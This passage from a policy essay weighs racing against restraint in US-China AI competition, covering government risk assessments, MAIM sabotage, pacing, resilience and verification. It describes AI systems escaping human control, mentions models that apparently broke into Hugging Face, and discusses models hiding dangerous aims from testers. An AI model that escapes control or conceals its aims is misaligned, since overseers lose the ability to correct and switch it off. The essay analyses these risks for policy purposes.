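The Act leaves national security to the member states, so European regulators assess loss of control as a danger to the public and have no duty to weigh it against the danger of losing to China. This keeps their assessment simple, but it leaves the comparison in premise 4 to ministers who worry about Europe's competitiveness, if anyone makes it at all. Since most frontier developers are outside Europe, the Union's main influence over them is access to its market. A company could keep its most advanced models out of Europe and go on building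 them at home.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned in a joint statement on frontier AI that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely.

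The Five Eyes cyber security agencies were warning about cyberattacks, not about losing control of AI. They addressed much of the warning to business leaders, telling them to get the basics right, act quickly and stop treating cyber resilience as a matter for the IT department. They presented preparation as a way to reassure customers and investors.

The advice would still help against escaped AI systems, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later. But it offers little guidance on whether to slow AI development, because a government worried only about attackers might want faster progress to improve its defences.

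### Other governments

In November 2023 the countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories included the United States, China, Canada, India, Israel and Singapore. They agreed that it was urgent to understand these risks better, but they did not say how likely loss of control was, and the wording was general enough for many governments to sign without committing to much.

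Canada's Privy Council Office has also taken part in scenario planning. Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. Its best-known statement on AI is Vladimir Putin's remark, which Drexel quotes, that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". This is premise 1, and if Putin believes it, he should also worry about an AI that nobody controls, but the remark doesn't mention that risk.

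### How the assessments compare

| | Who judges the risk | How likely | What is at stake | What compels action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI and MI5's new centre | A "potential" risk in 2025, more urgent by late 2026 | National security | No AI-specific law as of January 2026 |
| China | The cyberspace regulator and its standards bodies | Cannot be ruled out | Party control, national security and human survival, weighed against development | Guidelines and technical standards |
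| European Union | Developers, under the Commission's supervision | Assessed for each model | Public safety and fundamental rights | The AI Act, with fines |

None of these assessments gives a public probability of losing control of AI, and neither do the American government's main policy documents, so it is impossible to calculate what any government thinks a month of delay is worth. British intelligence chiefs and Chinese regulators treat loss of control as a national harm in its own right, more openly than the American executive branch does. But in the speeches and documents above, they don't say how much speed their governments would give up to avoid it, which is what an American official would most want to know.

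The public evidence outside the United States is thin. For Britain it consists largely of a few speeches, AISI's research and some ministerial answers. For China it is mainly a non-binding framework and some guidelines, which most foreign analysts read in translation, and commentaries by people who helped to shape or explain them. Intelligence agencies keep their detailed assessments secret. Americans who confidently assert that Beijing doesn't care about losing control, or that it would stop if Washington did, are going beyond this evidence.

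## Whether racing or restraint better serves the national interest

Security analysts have been bolder than governments in proposing what to do about the risk of losing control of AI. Some would restrain everyone, some would threaten the rival, and at least one thinks faster development could make the world safer. Their strategies rest on different assumptions:

| Strategy | The danger of losing control | The rival | What a country must be able to detect |
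|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | Serious, and worse in a race | Would stop if others did | A secret superintelligence project |
| Threats of sabotage | Serious enough to justify an attack | Responds to threats | How close the rival is to superintelligence |
| Fast, open development | Manageable | Most dangerous when it is guessing | Roughly how capable the rival's models are |
| Pacing | Greatest when AI helps build stronger AI | Well behind, or willing to slow down too | Faults in a company's own models |
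| Resilience | Real, but mostly gradual and survivable | Could do anything | Attacks and accidents at home |

### Why a rival's accident matters

An AI system that escapes in China could copy itself onto computers in the United States, and vice versa, so each country has a stake in how carefully the other develops AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that neither government would gain if the other's AI escaped human control completely. Similarly, each might occasionally like to break into the other's nuclear command system, but on the whole would rather the other's weapons were secure.

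Suppose the United States and China both build superintelligence, and each system has an independent 10% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is 19%. If the United States halves its own system's chance of escaping, that figure falls to 14.5%. If it also shares the method and China gets the same result, the figure falls to just under 10%, about twice the reduction the United States achieves alone.

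Sharing safety methods has drawbacks, though. Methods that make AI more reliable also make it more useful, including to a rival's army. They could also make racing more tempting. In the worked example of a race between two states, once the risk of racing alone fell below about 9%, a state gained by racing even if its rival had stopped. These are good reasons to be selective about what to share. Incident reports, containment techniques and shutdown procedures would help a rival stop a runaway system without helping it much to build a stronger one.

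### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers they see in a race (war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home) as barriers that a country must overcome in turn. For illustration, a country with an 80% chance of getting past each barrier would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three.

Racing to build superintelligence could lead to war, because a rival that expects it to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid such an attack, and each undermines the case for racing. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it isn't racing. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is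 so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma for the United States, because its lead shrinks if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war.

Rendall and colleagues consider the risks of defeat, war and lost control together, and describe how a war could start without anyone planning it. AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that feared falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Hidden cyberattacks could also mislead both sides into going to war, each expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking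 China into a race it hasn't clearly joined.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to someone who believes that superintelligence brings decisive military advantage. An American official who simply wants better AI than China's in hospitals, factories and fighter jets can accept the whole argument and still pursue that goal. They concede that pursuing a general technological advantage need not include a race to superintelligence. Their case therefore counts heavily against Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to race for a lead, but much less against ordinary competition.

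Supporters of a race might also reply that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be no better than an uncontrolled American one, so America may as well race. This argument holds if China is certain to build superintelligence. Mutual restraint requires a way to make that less likely, either through an agreement that each side can verify or through a threat.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the best-known threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from making such a bid.

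The sabotage would start small. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and then insiders or hackers could quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors reassure rivals, so that small attacks don't grow into a war.

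Loss of control is central to the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in "Superintelligence Strategy". A state whose rival approaches superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control and uses the system against it or loses control. It doesn't need to know which will happen to want the project stopped. MAIM thus uses fear of an accident to enforce restraint without a treaty or much trust.

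RAND's analysts were quick to object. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published a commentary on the strategy within days. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later repeated and extended its main criticisms:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
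- Superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.
- A country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry.

Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither side gained by striking first. MAIM instead relies on a constant readiness to strike first to keep the peace, and Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

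Poor detection makes the trigger easier to set off. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government might miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for one. If two governments each review the other's progress every month and wrongly see an emergency in 1% of reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is about 70%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can deter leaders only if they already believe that rivals will attack an advanced AI project, and some important decision-makers may not be aware of the threat. They also argue that under years of mutual sabotage, each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals. Training AI to be hostile to part of humanity could make serious misalignment more likely.

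In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same result.

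This finding complicates the strategies on both sides, because the leading country may be more dangerous than the one behind. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect the country that is behind to attack. But if the United States had just built AGI, it might be tempted to bomb Chinese data centres to remain the only country with it. Anyone who recommends a long lead as the safe option has to explain why the United States would resist that temptation.

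The newsletter Import AI argued that convincing leaders of how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. MAIM depends on leaders believing this about AI's potential. A briefing that convinced a president could therefore make them both more cautious about building superintelligence and more willing to bomb a rival's project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into a permanent advantage without responding, so states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. For them, the useful question is how to make those threats less likely to end in war. This is a strong reply to people who find MAIM distasteful, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who doubts that there will be a single moment of danger for states to react to. If he is right, states may never agree that the moment for sabotage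 has come.

Covert sabotage could also help cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. A hacker who corrupts a model's training may not know what the damaged model will do, and the attack could weaken the model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact.

### Whether speed could calm the rivalry

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments don't know what their rivals have, intend or would tolerate, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open move to AGI would shorten the pre-AGI period.

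She also expects AGI, once it exists, to help governments avoid war. They could use it to simulate how a rival would see a blockade or sanctions, and rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to go to war by mistake. She pictures AGI as a tool for prediction and planning, not as an artificial person.

Brundage draws the opposite conclusion about speed in the next chapter. He thinks competition makes developers cut corners, and cites evidence from the companies. Two years before he wrote, some developers held back finished models for many months. By 2025, their published reports described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage notes that companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

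He lists four crises that this haste makes more likely: a "flash war" between automated systems that escalates before people can step in, a pre-emptive war, a catastrophic attack by a state or terrorists, and loss of control. Moving faster might shorten the period of uncertainty that Kreps worries about, but it would leave less time to prevent these crises.

Kreps assumes moderate openness, in which governments can see published test results and the scale of each other's computing. This weakens her argument as a case for racing, because a race tends to destroy that openness. Most of the calming effect she describes also seems to come from the openness, which countries could have at a slower pace.

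Her argument also depends on her timetable. She put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and decades of murky competition would be alarming. But the median practitioner in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AGI in 2032. If the murky period will last only a few more years, acceleration would shorten it by less.

Kreps suggests that armed forces test AI systems for known faults and keep records of them, much as they do for aircraft. This is sensible advice for systems that sometimes give wrong answers, but it doesn't address systems that hide what they are doing.

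### What nuclear weapons still deter

James Fearon challenges the belief, shared by Katzke, Hendrycks and many supporters of a race, that superintelligence could overturn the nuclear balance. To overturn it, a country would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop every one that the enemy launched. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. For example, if a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37%.

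The defender could also make the job harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and choosing routes at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them. Missile submarines could move into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the country behind it.

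Fearon's best evidence is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a great-power conflict was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and how much a country cares about the outcome can matter as much as how strong it is. By this reasoning, an AGI that doubled China's economy would not let China conquer the United States.

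If this is right, the harm from a rival's victory (*V* in premise 4's inequality) is far smaller than that premise suggests. Fearon therefore sees no justification for a panicked arms race or pre-emptive attacks.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, but his reasoning offers little comfort about it. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening what a government values, such as its cities and its hold on power. An AI that has escaped human control may have nothing like that to lose. America's arsenal therefore protects the country much better against a Chinese superintelligence that obeys Beijing than against one that obeys nobody, which strengthens the case for restraint.

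Supporters of racing still have two good answers. First, Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory or attack American forces in the western Pacific during an invasion of Taiwan, so a lead in AI would have some military value. Second, leaders may not believe Fearon. In his chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, even if experts know better. A president who wrongly thinks the nuclear deterrent is about to fail may still race or launch a strike.

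### Slowing down on purpose

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It asked that governments be able to slow development, which is a smaller request than asking them to slow it. That ability would be worthwhile even for an official who had not decided whether to use it.

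Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but under his plan frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

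The waiting period falls at the point where AI begins to improve AI. It delays research by less than its full length, since a developer could keep working with its older model. If the new model would make research 50% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. If it would triple the pace, the same wait delays research by 40 days. The delay therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

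Repeated waits could use up the American lead. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly seven months, and two 90-day waits a year would use up at most six of those. The actual loss would be smaller because American developers would keep working during the waits and Chinese developers copy some of what they release. Over several years, though, preserving the lead would require another measure, such as tighter chip controls or a matching Chinese rule. Without one, people who fear China have a reasonable objection to the plan.

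A second objection is that 90 days may be too short to discover whether a model has hidden dangerous aims. With a fixed deadline, developers could be allowed to continue before anyone knows the answer. Amodei proposes giving officials the power to block training, but this would help only if they used it when the evidence was unclear.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same charge in September. The charge is partly right, because evaluators and risk assessments cost large and small developers about the same, which puts a heavier burden on newcomers. But the waiting period would usually affect established companies such as Anthropic, since it applies to whoever has just built a much stronger model. Congress could also exempt small developers from the other requirements.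 Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, the rules might still reduce the risk.

### Preparing for whatever comes

Other analysts would put less effort into controlling the pace of AI and more into surviving the results. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out one version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. One reason is that they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

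They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to reform institutions. Their position implies that the race is less decisive, but not that AI is harmless. If AI's effects depend on hospitals, courts and armies learning to use it, a developer a few months ahead gains less, and there is more time to correct mistakes.

RAND's analysts reach a similar position from military strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open, whatever course the technology takes. They say this strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience. He would add better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and promises by the United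 States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

Resilience is attractive because it requires little from other countries. A country can protect its power grid without signing a treaty, trusting China or knowing when superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr argues that resilience would also calm a crisis, since a country that can withstand an attack has less reason to strike first.

Resilience offers the least protection against the worst outcome. Jackson finds that it matters more as AI accidents grow more severe, but a society can't recover from extinction. Kapoor and his co-authors would probably reply that policies built around extinction require confidence about a future nobody can predict, while resilience helps in nearly all other scenarios. That is a fair reason to invest in resilience, but it doesn't show that resilience is enough. Somebody who sees even a small chance of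 permanently losing control of AI would also want to try to prevent it.

Protecting AI from attack can also make it harder to control. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening the data centres that run AI, with spare capacity in case an enemy attacks. These measures would help the system survive a Chinese strike, but would also make it harder for Americans to switch off. And if every country hid its data centres, inspectors would struggle to check any agreement to limit what happens inside them.

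### What an agreement would have to check

An agreement between rivals needs a shared standard, a way to check whether each side meets it, and consequences for a side that doesn't. Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on common standards for human oversight of AI, protection of the most capable models against theft, and safeguards that stop AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, would accept none of these standards without proof that China complied.

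The location of computing power is the easiest thing to check. A few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that print them. Large data centres are expensive to build and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still have to find out what they were being used for and who controlled them, because a company can rent a data centre abroad.

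Brundage describes one solution as compute accounting. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors can work out the most a data centre could have done and ask its owner to explain most of it. The aim is to keep unexplained work, or "dark compute", small. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of its work, a secret run of the same size using the remaining 5% would take about 19 months.

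That is less reassuring once training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a year later the hidden 5% could produce an equally capable model in about three months. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty that covered only larger training runs would have missed those models.

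This weakens Katzke and Futerman's case for verification. They argued that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, though they acknowledged in a footnote that better algorithms could change that. Counting chips is still useful, since Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But an agreement would have to measure what models can do as well as how much computing went into them.

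Measuring models requires looking inside companies, and governments have objections to that besides the risk of cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is an especially difficult case for arms control, because civilian and military systems look alike and are used throughout the economy. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, with watermarks or separate hardware.

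Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory to superintelligence and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that a project to build it would be easier to distinguish from ordinary business software, and that no economy would yet depend on it. Countries could keep the computers that train such systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the armed forces. This argument is persuasive if a government sets up a project to build superintelligence, but less so if superintelligence grows out of commercial models.

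New technology may ease the problem. Brundage suggests special hardware that could confirm that an AI system had not changed, or was still obeying a rule, without revealing the system itself. Neither side could rely on this yet. In the meantime, companies and governments could announce major releases in advance, visit each other's laboratories and do joint safety research. Amodei's plan raises a further difficulty, because satellites cannot detect whether a developer is using its newest model to build the next one. Checking that would probably require inspectors with access to the developer's internal records.

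Inspections need not be perfect, but they must be more reliable the more the two sides fear each other. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is complying, and inspectors catch a cheat 70% of the time and never accuse an honest party. After a clean inspection, Washington's confidence rises to 83%. In the worked example, restraint required 80% confidence when a rival's win was as bad as one's own win was good, so this inspection would be enough. When the rival's win was three times as bad, restraint required 93% confidence, and inspectors would have to catch about 89% of cheats.

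Brundage's penalties for violations would range from tariffs and chip export restrictions to chips that suppliers can disable remotely. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action. This threat resembles MAIM, but it would follow the breach of a rule that both sides had accepted, whereas an attack under MAIM would follow one government's guess about a rival's progress.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

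The United States and China are still far from anything like this, but they have begun to talk. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, an early step that Brundage cites.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel may be the most useful result so far. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted this kind of back channel. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed them why they needed it. But a channel does not oblige either government to use it or to admit that one of its companies has lost control of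 a model.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The public accounts of what they agreed differ in scope:

- Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed and that Xi agreed, but he gave no details.
- China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).
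- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

"Human control" could therefore mean keeping people involved in military decisions or keeping control of the AI itself. Bessent was talking about the first, with soldiers and commanders staying involved when AI helps to choose a target or plan an attack. A country could fully honour that promise while its companies raced to build superintelligence. That promise also would not address a model that escaped from a laboratory, because the model would not be making military decisions for anyone.

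The Chinese wording is broad enough to cover superintelligence. It echoes Xi's speech in Shanghai in July and the regulators' warnings about AI that competes with humans for power. But neither government has publicly said that the wording means a limit on development, a test models must pass or a right to inspect. Trump had called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax two months earlier, so he is unlikely to have understood the wording as a promise to slow down.

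The two governments could use the dialogue to settle which meaning they intend. They could start by defining which incidents each must report to the other, and whether these include a model escaping during a company's own tests. Neither side would have to slow down to do this. It would also give each some evidence about whether the other sees loss of control as a danger to itself, which is the most important unknown in the case for mutual restraint.
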